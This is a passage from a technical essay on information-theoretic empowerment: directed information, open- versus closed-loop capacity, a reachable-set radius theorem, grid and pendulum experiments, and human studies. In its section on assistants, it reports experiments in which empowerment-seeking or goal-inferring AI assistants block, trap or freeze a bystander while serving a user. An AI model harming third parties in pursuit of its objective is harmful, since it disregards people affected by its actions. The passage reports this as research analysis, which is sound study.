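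Both definitions nevertheless measure the capacity of a channel whose input is a skill, with the last reading as the output in one and the whole sequence of readings in the other. Suppose each skill's label picks a deterministic policy that reacts only to past readings. The label and the readings so far then determine the actions, and the label affects the next reading only through those actions. So the mutual information between the label and the whole sequence of readings equals the directed information from actions to readings. Capdepuy notes that Klyubin, without knowing of Massey's work, had already reached an equivalent quantity by adding an outside variable as the source of the information.

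With the same feedback, the whole-record value is always at least as large as the last-reading value, because the record contains the last reading. It can be much larger. If an agent can reliably switch a lamp on or off at each of three steps, the whole-record value is 3 bits, while the last-reading value is only 1 bit.

Directed information measures the agent's influence only if the outcome includes whatever the agent reacts to. Suppose the agent sees a coin that the sensor readings don't show and copies it in its next action. The following reading then reveals the coin. The directed information is 1 bit, even though the action only predicts the reading and doesn't affect it. The whole-record definition should therefore be used either with feedback from the readings alone, or with feedback from the states and the full sequence of states as the outcome.

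Kim (2007), in *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback*, shows that directed information also determines how fast information can be sent reliably over some channels with feedback. If a channel's output depends on noise and a fixed number of recent inputs, its capacity with feedback is the maximum directed information per step, in the limit of long sequences. Because this result is about long sequences, a value of 1 bit over a short episode does not mean that the agent can send one bit without error in that episode.

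Taking the whole record as the outcome also makes the calculation easier, because it keeps apart the overlapping futures that rule out a recursion for open-loop empowerment. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, derive a recursion for an agent that sees the state and whose outcome is the sequence of states. For n steps it reads

𝔈ₙ(s) = max { I(A; S′ | s) + E[𝔈ₙ₋₁(S′)] }, over the action probabilities in state s,

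where S′ is the next state and E is the average over it. The value is what the agent can convey in the next step plus what it can expect to convey afterwards. Tiomkin and Tishby solve the maximisation with an extension of Blahut–Arimoto in which the score of an action also includes the value expected later on.

In a deterministic world, the recursion reduces to counting distinguishable futures. If the two possible next states have values of 0 and 2 bits, they have 1 and 4 distinguishable futures, so the present state has 5 and its value is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The final result is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* also observes.

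### Traps and noisy grids

Gregor and colleagues built a grid world to show how misleading open-loop values can be. A narrow corridor leads into an open square with cells coloured like a chessboard. On one colour, only left and right are safe, and on the other, only up and down. Any other action, including staying put, sends the agent to a corner from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe moves also sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that has committed to a sequence of actions soon loses track of the colour it is standing on, while an agent that can see its position always knows which moves are safe.

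Suppose an agent must pass k tests before reaching four buttons, each of which lights a different colour. In each test, a fair coin shows whether left or right is safe, and a wrong move leaves the agent stuck permanently. Any fixed sequence of moves gets through with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the final reading carries 2/2ᵏ bits, which is 1 bit with one test, 0.5 with two, and 0.25 with three. An agent that watches the coins can be sure of reaching any of the four colours, or of getting stuck if it chooses to. These five certain outcomes give it log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, however many tests there are.

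The trap-filled grid behaves the same way. Gregor and colleagues used Blahut–Arimoto to compute exact open-loop empowerment for one to six steps. Inside the square, the values were low and fell as the sequences grew longer, so an agent guided by them would stay in the corridor. When they trained skills that react to the state, the agent learned to travel safely to different places in the square. They write that closed-loop empowerment grows quadratically with the length of the skill. The number of reachable cells grows quadratically, but empowerment in bits grows only with the logarithm of that number.

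They also compared the two kinds of agent in grids with no traps, where the environment pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. The figures below are effective numbers of end states, obtained by converting the estimated information back into a count:

| Grid | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 by 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
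| Four rooms, 9 by 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, 25 by 25, the open-loop agent has about 2.2 bits and the closed-loop agent about 5.5. The ratio between their counts of effective states rises from 3.5 in the smallest four-room grid to nearly 10 in the largest, because an agent that cannot correct its course drifts further on a longer journey. Feedback does not cancel the noise completely, since the learned agent reached about 403 effective states in the same grid without noise.

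All of these counts are estimates from trained networks, and the closed-loop ones should be read with some caution. For this experiment, Gregor and colleagues used their second algorithm, which has no separate labels. One network chooses each action from the history so far, and a second network, the decoder, predicts that action from the same history and the final observation. For the open-loop agent, they gave the networks only the start and end states, but the closed-loop decoder also receives the observations along the way. With the visible coin, such a decoder would assign 1 bit to a blind agent, because the coin and the colour together reveal the action. The 45.9 therefore estimates a quantity that can be larger than the information skills transmit to the end state alone. The trap-filled grid gives cleaner evidence, because the open-loop values there are exact and the decoder must identify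 each skill from its end point.

### When feedback makes little difference

Salge and colleagues took a different view in their 2013 survey. Their working hypothesis was that feedback would make little qualitative or quantitative difference in most scenarios but would greatly increase the computation required. They offered no argument for this, and they also mention an example from Capdepuy in which feedback increases empowerment.

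The hypothesis is exactly right in a deterministic world with a known starting state. The agent can calculate every sensor reading in advance, so a policy that reacts to the readings amounts to a fixed sequence of actions. This covers the 10 by 10 maze and similar grid worlds, which supplied many of the early results on empowerment. Feedback also makes no difference with a horizon of one step, because there is no later action to adjust.

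Noise alone doesn't make feedback valuable either. If a faulty lamp responds to each press of the switch nine times in ten, regardless of what happened before, knowing that the last press failed doesn't help with the next one. The lamp is a channel without memory, and Capdepuy recalls the classical result that feedback cannot increase the capacity of such a channel, although it can make the coding simpler.

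Feedback matters when a random event changes what later actions will do and the agent can observe the event in time. Treating the whole record as the outcome sometimes removes the advantage of feedback, as with the visible coin, but not if a wrong move destroys later options. With one test before the four buttons, the whole record carries at most 2 bits open-loop and 2.32 bits closed-loop. If an open-loop agent gets stuck, the record shows that it did, but not which button it would have pressed.

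Whether such worlds count as "most scenarios" depends on which scenarios we sample. The hypothesis holds for mazes, but it is a poor guide to driving, walking through a crowd or any long task in which small errors accumulate. The trap-filled grid also contradicts the claim about quality, because feedback there changes which place has the higher value, and an agent that seeks empowerment acts on that comparison.

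### The radius of the reachable set

The reachable set contains every probability distribution over outcomes that the agent's permitted policies can bring about from a given state. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that closed-loop empowerment is the radius of this set. To measure distance they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)],

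which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as p puts probability on outcomes that q makes unlikely. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, since D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) usually differ. The score d(a) in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is this same divergence, from the results of one action sequence to the average results.

Write R(s) for the reachable set from state s. The theorem is

𝔈(s) = min over q of max over p in R(s) of D(p ‖ q).

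Empowerment is the distance, in bits, from a central distribution q to the furthest point in the reachable set, where q is chosen to make that distance as small as possible.

The proof has three steps:

1. A skill's label affects the outcome only through the distribution that its policy brings about. We can therefore forget the labels and let the agent choose directly among points of R(s), with some probability for each.
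2. For any q, the average divergence of the chosen points from q equals the mutual information plus the divergence of their average from q. The furthest point is at least as far away as the average one, so the radius cannot be smaller than the mutual information.
3. Take the choice that maximises the mutual information, and use the average of the chosen points as the centre. No point of R(s) can then be further away than 𝔈(s), because giving such a point a little probability would raise the mutual information above its maximum. The radius is therefore no larger than 𝔈(s) either.

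For the lamp with the one-sided fault, the centre is the distribution with a 20% chance of "bright". Both actions are 0.322 bits from it, and this distance is the lamp's capacity.

Ji and colleagues also prove that every skill the best agent uses lies at a corner of the reachable set, at the maximum distance from the centre. Deterministic policies can reach every corner, so the agent needs randomness only to choose the label and gains nothing by adding it within a skill.

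Their own setting differs from the fixed-horizon one only in that the run ends at a random time. It continues after each step with a fixed probability γ, and the outcome is the state when it ends. This randomness lowers the values. For example, suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent's first move must take it to one of two places that it can never leave. One run in ten ends before the move, so the agent has 0.9 bits instead of 1. But the three steps of the proof do not depend on how a run ends, or on whether the agent sees states or readings. They apply to any fixed outcome and any set of permitted policies, provided that the label can select any policy in the set. In the open-loop case, the permitted policies are fixed sequences.

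In the visible-coin example, with the final colour as the outcome, each distribution can be described by its probability of red. The open-loop set is the single point ½, with radius 0. Feedback extends the set to the interval from 0 to 1. The centre is still ½, and each end is 1 bit away from it, so the radius is now 1 bit.

If the outcome is the whole record, two numbers describe each distribution: the chance of red after heads and the chance of red after tails. The possible pairs form a square, whose corners are the four responses in the table at the start. Open-loop policies reach only the diagonal from "always left" to "always right", but an agent that watches the coin can reach the whole square. All four corners are 1 bit from the centre, so the square has the same radius as the diagonal, even though it is a much larger set.

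Empowerment depends only on the reachable set, so two models that give an agent the same reachable set give it the same empowerment. For a given reachable set, it doesn't matter how many actions the agent has, how many policies lead to the same distribution, or what happens inside the model on the way to the outcome. Two models can also give the agent the same empowerment with different reachable sets, as the diagonal and the square show.

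Empowerment also cannot fall when the reachable set grows. From any centre, the furthest point of a larger set is at least as far away as the furthest point of a smaller set inside it. An extra action, a better memory or a clearer view of the state therefore cannot reduce an agent's empowerment, as long as the agent can ignore it and the outcome stays the same. For a given outcome, empowerment with state feedback is at least as high as with reading feedback, which is at least as high as with no feedback.

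Open-loop values could fall with the horizon in the trap-filled grid because the condition about the outcome was not met. The position after six steps is a different outcome from the position after one, so the six-step set of policies does not contain the one-step set.

The theorem also implies that feedback increases empowerment if and only if some policy that reacts to events produces a distribution further from the centre of the open-loop set than that set's radius. If no such policy exists, every distribution in the larger set is still within the old radius of the old centre. If one does, the agent can raise its mutual information by using that policy occasionally. For the colour of the visible coin's display, the open-loop radius is 0 and a policy that always produces red lies 1 bit from the centre, so feedback helps. The same policy also lies 1 bit from the centre for the whole record,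 but the radius there is already 1, so it doesn't increase empowerment.

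## How does an agent behave when it seeks empowerment?

An agent can use any of several rules to choose actions based on empowerment values, and these rules produce very different behaviour. None requires an external reward, so empowerment counts as an *intrinsic motivation*. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) takes the term from the psychologists Ryan and Deci, who define it as doing something for its inherent satisfaction rather than for a separate result.

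A drive to seek empowerment can evolve without having survival as its aim. An animal that gets burned moves away because it feels pain, without having to work out its risk of death. Salge and colleagues propose in their 2013 survey that a preference for having options works similarly. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they know this without imagining their whole lives with and without one.

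Unlike curiosity, the best-known intrinsic motivation, which leads an agent to where it can learn something, empowerment leads an agent to where it has control according to its model. If the agent already has plenty of control, it has no reason to explore further.

### Being in control and exerting control

Ji and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent using the example of a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. One agent climbs to the top and stays there, because it can take any of the trails down from that point. The other walks down, taking a different trail for each skill it has learned.

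*Potential empowerment* is another name for the capacity 𝔈(s). An agent that seeks it treats this number as a reward and chooses its policy π to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ 𝔈(sₜ) ], summing over time steps t,

where sₜ is the state at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less.

*Effective empowerment* is the information that a particular set of skills actually transmits:

I(Z; S₊ | s), with every label Z equally likely,

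where S₊ is the state in which the run ends. There is no maximum in this definition. A skill learner supplies one by adjusting its policies until an observer could tell from the end state which skill it had used. The best value it can reach from s is 𝔈(s), so the two kinds of agent have the same number in view. The skill learner tries to attain it from where it starts, while the potential-seeking agent looks for a state where it is higher. Capdepuy had already drawn this distinction in his thesis, and Ji and colleagues observe that recent work often blurs it.

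Skill discovery belongs on the effective side, because it teaches the agent how to use its starting point but gives it no reason to find a better one. For example, Gregor and colleagues trained thirty skills, each of which led to a different part of a grid.

Some methods combine the two objectives. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that is rewarded at every step for how easily its action can be inferred from the resulting change of state. To maximize its total reward over time, the agent must both choose actions with distinguishable results and move to places where more actions have distinct results. It may then settle in a small area with many states to switch between, and never see the rest of the world.

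### Ranking the next states

In practice, most agents that seek potential empowerment look only one step ahead. For each action a, they average the empowerment of the states it might lead to,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) 𝔈(s′), summing over the next states s′,

and take the action with the highest average. Shah and colleagues use the same rule for groups, with each agent assuming that the others do nothing.

The empowerment of the present state, 𝔈(s), does not appear in this formula. It is the same whichever action the agent chooses, so it can't affect the choice. Two models may therefore give the present state the same empowerment and still lead the agent to act differently, because they differ about the states that come next.

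Two of the drinks machines show how. The coin-lottery machine makes its draw at payment and the button-lottery machine at the first press. They are input-output trace equivalent, so open-loop empowerment before payment is the same at every horizon. Now consider one-step empowerment just after payment:

- In either "paid" state of the coin-lottery machine, one button gives a drink and every other action leaves the display at "paid". The agent has two certain outcomes and 1 bit.
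- In the "paid" state of the button-lottery machine, each button gives its drink half the time and otherwise leaves the display unchanged, as inserting another coin always does. The best mixture presses each button a third of the time, and the capacity is log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits.

Suppose the agent must either pay at a lottery machine or walk over to a lamp. The lamp responds correctly to its switch nineteen times in twenty, which gives the agent 0.71 bits of empowerment. The agent pays if the machine is a coin-lottery one and goes to the lamp if it is a button-lottery one, even though no agent could tell the two machines apart by using them.

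The difference arises because the rule above computes a capacity for each hidden state and then averages the capacities. A customer who sees only "paid" doesn't know which button works, and would have to average the two hidden states' probabilities before computing a capacity. That gives 0.58 bits for both machines, and the customer goes to the lamp either way. So the agent responds to the difference between the machines only because it scores states that its sensors cannot distinguish.

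### Mazes, boxes, keys and doors

In a maze, the one-step rule moves the agent to cells with higher and higher values until no neighbour is better. The agent then stops, since it can stay put, even if it could reach a better cell by first passing through worse ones.

The correlation between empowerment and closeness, described earlier for a maze, also appears in other worlds. In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv studied random networks and a grid with a box that the agent could push. They compared empowerment with closeness centrality, a measure of how few steps separate a state from all the others, and found a strong association, except when the agent was too far from the box to reach it within its horizon. When Salge and colleagues reviewed this work, nobody had characterised the worlds in which the association holds.

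The agent's sensors also affect which places attract the agent. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an open grid and computed five-step empowerment for four agents, which differed in whether they could push the box and whether they could perceive it. For the agent that could do both, empowerment rose near the box, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. For the agent that could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was the same in every cell. When the box was fixed, empowerment fell near it because it blocked movement, and perceiving it made no difference.

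Ji and colleagues tested the closed-loop version in three small grids. They computed each state's empowerment with Blahut–Arimoto from a large sample of the corners of its reachable set, so their values are lower bounds. Then they used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train a policy with those values as rewards.

In an open 5 by 5 room, the agent went to the middle, from which its skills covered every cell. The second grid added walls and a key, which the agent needed to enter certain parts of the grid. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway, and the key was at the top. After training, it fetched the key first and then went to the middle of the room. Empowerment in this grid is highest when the agent is in the middle and has the key, which a map of distances between cells would not show.

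The third grid was 8 by 8, with a doorway in the walls. When γ was 0.5 and a run lasted only a step or two, empowerment was high in the doorway and in the middle of each side. When γ was 0.95 and a run lasted about twenty steps, empowerment was concentrated at the doorway, so an agent that can stay put would wait there.

Ji and colleagues explain why agents that seek empowerment are drawn to doorways with a result about how long it takes to reach a state. Suppose an agent wants to end a run in a particular state and restarts from s until it does. It can pick a new skill at random for each run, or commit to one skill that leads there. Empowerment is the average reduction in runs from committing, measured as the difference between the logarithms of the expected numbers of runs. For example, if four skills lead with certainty to four different rooms, picking at random takes four runs on average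 and committing takes one, so the reduction is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits. This difference equals the usual formula for mutual information because the expected number of runs is one divided by the chance of success in each run. In a doorway, the choice of skill decides which side the agent ends up on, so committing greatly reduces the expected number of runs.

The key and doorway results make the idea of a "central" state much more precise, but they come from grids of at most 64 cells with a known model. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions. Most large-scale work has been on skills.

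### Balancing poles and building stairs

Empowerment can replace the goal that engineers usually write by hand for balancing a pole. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* treats zero empowerment as the death of the system, and reports that an agent choosing actions by their local empowerment balances the pole from a wide range of starting positions. An agent using the same method can also ride a simulated bicycle.

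In Salge and colleagues' pendulum simulation, the controller tries out five possible accelerations in its model at each moment and picks the one whose next state has the highest empowerment. The pendulum swings back and forth, rises to the upright position and stays there. On the way, it passes through states with lower empowerment than those it has left. A moving pendulum cannot hold its position, so it continues past local peaks in empowerment where an agent in a maze would stop.

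With other limits on the motor's power or other time steps, the pendulum keeps swinging or hangs at the bottom instead. A strong motor can move the pendulum from the bottom to every relevant position, so the agent gains little by raising it first. Leaving it down makes sense for an agent that seeks options, but not if the goal is to balance the pendulum.

An agent can also raise its empowerment by changing its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani placed agents in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. Agents with different bodies and abilities left different structures behind. In a world with hazards, the agent first secured its survival and then made more of the world accessible. Because the method estimated empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, agents found different solutions to the same problem.

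### Do people seek empowerment?

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, looked for a drive for empowerment in 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game gives no external reward, yet on average people tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements.

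The researchers measured an element's empowerment by counting the distinct elements it can help create. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. This count is simpler than a channel capacity, but it follows the logic of ranking next states, since a combination's value depends on what its result makes possible.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment (regression coefficient 0.47, compared with 0.04 for simulated random play). They were also more likely to keep playing after creating empowering elements (0.41), whereas success alone made them more likely to stop (−0.31). Brändle and colleagues suggest that players like to end on a success.

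The players did not know the full list of combinations, so they could seek empowerment only by guessing. To approximate their guesses, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks on part of the list, using representations of word meanings learned from Wikipedia. A mixture of empowerment and a preference for rarely used elements described the players' choices. The researchers then ran two online experiments with simpler versions of the game, one with meaningful elements and one without. The effect of empowerment appeared only in the version with meaningful elements.

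This is good evidence that people use what they know about the world to judge what an object will lead to, but weaker evidence for a general drive towards control. Players may find "human" more interesting than "alien" for other reasons, and removing the meanings would remove that interest too. However, other studies support Brändle and colleagues' findings. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* cites work in which adults maximised empowerment and associated it with "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery, and other work in which children and adults used empowerment to help work out what causes what. Age may also matter. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* compares children with adults in a version of the same game, because earlier research had found that children are more inclined to seek out uncertainty.

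### Raising somebody else's empowerment

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants could still help by giving the person more options. *AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", gives the example of a robot that can open doors for someone whose destination it doesn't know. The robot opens the doors that would increase the person's empowerment, because guessing a destination risks opening the wrong door. The method adds a measure of human empowerment to ordinary reinforcement learning, using a substitute that takes less computation than the exact value. It was the first method of its kind to work with real users.

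Several agents that each pursue their own empowerment may help or hinder one another. When Shah and colleagues joined two pendulums with a tendon, agents of similar strength cooperated, but when their strengths were unequal, one dominated the other. When the 125 agents in their flock each pursued their own empowerment, the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, in which agents that tried to maximise the number of different views they could reach flew together.

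Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a third party. Their 5 by 5 grids contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere once reached. The researchers trained the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, or else to infer the user's goal and act on it. They said that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The percentages of layouts in which this happened were as follows, with 100 layouts in each row:

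| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. When the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, the assistant left the box in place, because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the empowerment calculation already allowed for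 a bystander moving at random.

These percentages count any drop, however small, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was as likely to be good as bad would score about 50%. Most of the figures for the empowerment-seeking assistant are near or below that. They show that concern for one person's options does not protect anyone else's, but not that it usually leaves others worse off than random interference would. The 96% figure is well above 50%, but it is for the assistant that pursued the user's goal.

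One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this, weighting the user and the bystander equally, in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. This remedy also requires somebody to decide how much each person's options should count, and the assistant has to know what actions each bystander could take.

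### Goals that are not yet known

All this work assumes that control is useful whatever an agent later wants. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that empowerment provides a motivation, independent of any task, that leads to behaviour useful for a range of goals. The examples of the key, the upright pole and the doorway are consistent with this. Salge and colleagues also raise the objection that an agent seeking empowerment will never seek out a desired state that has few options.

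The free-choice drinks machine is such a case. Before payment, the customer can keep the display at "ready" or change it to "paid", so empowerment is 1 bit. After payment, one more action can produce coffee, tea or no change, so empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Once a drink comes out, no action has any further effect, and empowerment is zero. A customer who ranks next states by their empowerment will therefore pay but never order. Because both buttons dispense a drink, the customer can stay in the paid state only by inserting more coins.

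Empowerment can be defended as a way to choose where an agent should wait for a goal, rather than which goal to pursue. Once the agent has a goal, it acts on that instead. In the experiments of Ji and colleagues, the agent first moves to a state with high potential empowerment and then performs a skill from there. They prove that this preparation helps on average under certain assumptions about the later rewards, but they also construct cases where it doesn't help. The defense also assumes that the agent will receive a goal and that somebody will tell it to stop preparing.

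Another reply is to have the agent maximize reward plus empowerment, with each bit of empowerment weighted by β. With γ at 0.9, waiting at "paid" forever is worth 1.58β ÷ (1 − 0.9), or about 15.8β, so the customer orders only if the drink's reward is larger than that. β has to be low enough for the agent to finish its task but high enough for empowerment to affect its behavior. Choosing β brings back some of the task-by-task design that Klyubin and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

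Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested such a sum in grid worlds that give a reward only at the end of the task. Their agent trains two networks to predict the next sensor reading, but only one receives the action as an input. The bonus is the difference between their errors, so it is large when the action strongly affects the next reading. They compared this agent with a curious one, which received a bonus for unfamiliar readings, and with one without a bonus, running each ten times.

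In a world of three rooms in a row, the empowerment bonus cut the plain learner's average training time from 6.7 million steps to 670,000, counting unsolved runs as ten million. The curious agent needed only 330,000. In a world with a locked door, the three agents did not differ reliably. In a corridor where the agent had to find a key behind one door to open another, the agent with the empowerment bonus learned fastest, taking 210,000 steps compared with 250,000 for the plain learner and 280,000 for the curious agent. The bonus measures the influence of the action just taken, so these results support effective empowerment as an aid to learning. The experiments didn't test whether an agent should first go where it could control the most.

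## Do two models with the same traces give the same empowerment?

Two models with the same possibility traces can give an agent very different amounts of empowerment. Two models with the same input-output traces always give it the same open-loop empowerment, and the same closed-loop empowerment if it reacts only to its sensor readings. If it can react to hidden states, its closed-loop empowerment may differ between the two models. No published theorem seems to state these results for empowerment, but each follows in a few lines from published definitions and lemmas.

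### One press on each machine

The free-choice and coin-lottery drinks machines have the same possibility traces. Suppose a customer inserts a coin and then presses one of the two buttons. The input is the choice of button, and the outcome is the final display. We measure empowerment before the customer inserts the coin, so the coin-lottery machine has not yet made its draw.

On the free-choice machine, the coffee button gives coffee and the tea button gives tea, so the customer has 1 bit of empowerment.

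On the coin-lottery machine, the pressed button works half the time, and otherwise the display still reads "paid". If the customer presses each button equally often, the display ends at "coffee" a quarter of the time, at "tea" a quarter of the time and at "paid" half the time. The display's entropy is then 1.5 bits, of which 1 bit remains once we know the button, because the press may have worked or failed. The mutual information is therefore half a bit, and no other mixture of presses gives more. This is an erasure channel, in which a message either arrives intact or is visibly lost. Its capacity is the fraction of messages that arrive, multiplied by the number of bits in each.

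Half a bit is an average, since the customer gets full control half the time and none otherwise. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, recalls Smith's objection to such averages. They can rate a system as largely secure even though it leaks an entire cryptographic key one time in eight. Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much the output improves an observer's chance of guessing the input on the first try. On the coin-lottery machine, the display raises that chance from ½ to ¾, which gives log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits. The free-choice machine still gives 1 bit, so the two machines differ on both measures.

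Reading feedback doesn't help the customer here, because the display reads "paid" whichever button works. State feedback does. A customer who can see which button works has four ways to respond:

| What the customer does | Coffee | Tea | No drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the working button | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Press the dead button | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always press coffee | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Always press tea | 0 | ½ | ½ |

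Pressing the working button and pressing the dead one never lead to the same display, so the customer can send 1 bit by choosing between them. The other two responses don't increase this amount, because their rows (the last two) are only half a bit from the centre of the reachable set, at ¼, ¼ and ½, while the first two rows are 1 bit from it.

This is the same number as for the free-choice machine, but it measures a different kind of control. The customer can decide whether to get a drink but not whether it is coffee or tea.

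The values differ more when there are more drinks. Suppose each machine has sixteen buttons and the lottery leaves only one working. The free-choice machine then has an empowerment of 4 bits, and the lottery machine has an open-loop empowerment of 4/16 = 0.25 bits. If the customer can see which button works before pressing one, the lottery machine's empowerment is still 1 bit, because the customer controls only whether a drink comes out.

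The restriction to one coin and one press also makes the machines look more alike than they are. If the customer may take any of the original three actions at each of the two steps, including pressing a button before paying or inserting two coins, empowerment is 2 bits for the free-choice machine. For the coin-lottery machine, it is log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits open-loop and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits with state feedback.

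### Possibilities without probabilities

Possibility traces leave out failed presses, but even if they included them, two models with the same traces could differ in empowerment. The lamp that obeys its switch nine times in ten allows the same possibilities as one that flickers regardless of its switch, yet only the first gives any empowerment.

Without their probabilities, the two lamps have the same diagram of states and transitions, so they are equivalent by every standard in van Glabbeek's spectrum, including bisimulation. Such a diagram is enough to check whether a program can get stuck, but it doesn't give the probabilities in the channel table, which we need to calculate a capacity.

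Take the process Q from the drinks example, which allows two ways of paying, one leading only to coffee and the other only to tea. The value of one press depends on how the choice between them comes about:

| What settles which button works | Empowerment (bits) | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 0.5 | Either drink, half the time |
| A lottery that picks coffee nine times in ten | 0.77 | Mostly coffee or no drink |
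| A fixed rule that always picks coffee | 1 | Coffee or no drink |
| A helper who knows which button the customer will press | 1 | Coffee or tea |
| An opponent who knows which button the customer will press | 0 | Nothing |

Researchers who study information leaks have met the same problem. *Formal approaches to information hiding* adapts an example of Morgan's in which a program has a secret number and its specification requires only that it choose a visible one. The program satisfies this specification if it always shows 0, which reveals nothing about the secret. It also does so if it shows the remainder after dividing the secret by 2, which reveals whether the secret is odd, or if it copies the secret, which reveals it completely.

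A worst-case rule, under which an opponent sets the odds, can replace the missing probabilities, but it must specify what the opponent knows. An opponent who doesn't know the customer's choice can do no better than a fair coin. If coffee works with probability λ, a customer who presses both buttons equally often transmits 1 − ½h(λ) bits, where h(λ) is the entropy of an event with probability λ, and this is always at least half a bit. An opponent who knows the choice in advance can reduce empowerment to zero. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) similarly argues that the decisions of the scheduler, the part of a system that resolves open choices, should not depend on the secret, since otherwise almost every protocol would count as insecure.

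The worst case in security is also the opposite of an agent's worst case. Mestel distinguishes "demonic" nondeterminism, which the user with the secret can exploit to send more information, from "innocent" nondeterminism, which depends only on previous events and not on the secret. Even in the innocent case, Mestel takes the maximum leak over the ways of settling the open choices, because that is what a security analyst fears. For Q this maximum is 1 bit, reached when the machine always picks coffee. An agent that wants guaranteed control should take the minimum instead.

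### Fixed sequences of actions

Input-output traces supply the missing probabilities. For a fixed sequence of actions, the chance of ending at a given reading is the sum over all the ways of getting there:

P(yₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), summing over y₁ to yₙ₋₁.

If two models are input-output trace equivalent, every term on the right is the same in both. Their channel tables are therefore identical, and so are their capacities. The same holds for any other outcome computed from the readings, such as the whole record or the number of times a light came on. For example, one press gives half a bit of open-loop empowerment on both the coin-lottery and the button-lottery machine.

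The proof assumes that the outcome depends only on the sensor readings. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* allows the outcome to be any function of the final state, and its examples hide some of the state's variables by design. Equal traces guarantee equal empowerment for such an outcome only if the sensor readings determine it.

The proof also assumes that the agent may use the same sequences in both models. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* notes that the result of its initial-budget test can differ from that of a stricter step-by-step check if the budget is replenished or the constraints depend on what happens along the way. If those constraints depend on hidden states, two models could predict the same readings after every sequence but allow the agent different sequences.

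### Policies that react to readings

With reading feedback, the agent has many more policies than fixed sequences, yet the probabilities for fixed sequences already determine what every such policy will do. To see why, divide the probability of one record by the probability of the same record with its last reading left off:

P(yᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = P(y₁, …, yᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ) ÷ P(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁).

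The left-hand side is the chance of the next reading, given everything the agent has done and observed. The denominator leaves out aᵢ because an action cannot change the readings that came before it. If the denominator is zero, the history never occurs and we can ignore it. Trace-equivalent models have the same numerator and denominator, so they give the same chance of each next reading after every history that can occur.

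For example, suppose a customer of the coin-lottery machine pays, presses coffee without success and then presses tea. The record "paid, paid" has probability ½ after the first two actions, and "paid, paid, tea" has probability ½ after all three. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 1, so the customer is certain to get tea. The calculation is the same for the button-lottery machine, although its draw happens later.

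The ratio comes from fixed sequences, and we still have to check that it holds when the agent picks aᵢ in response to what it has observed. It does, because the agent bases its choice only on the history, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Once we know the history, the choice tells us nothing more about the model's hidden state. We can therefore build the probability of a complete record step by step, from the policy π and the ratios. When we multiply the ratios, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves

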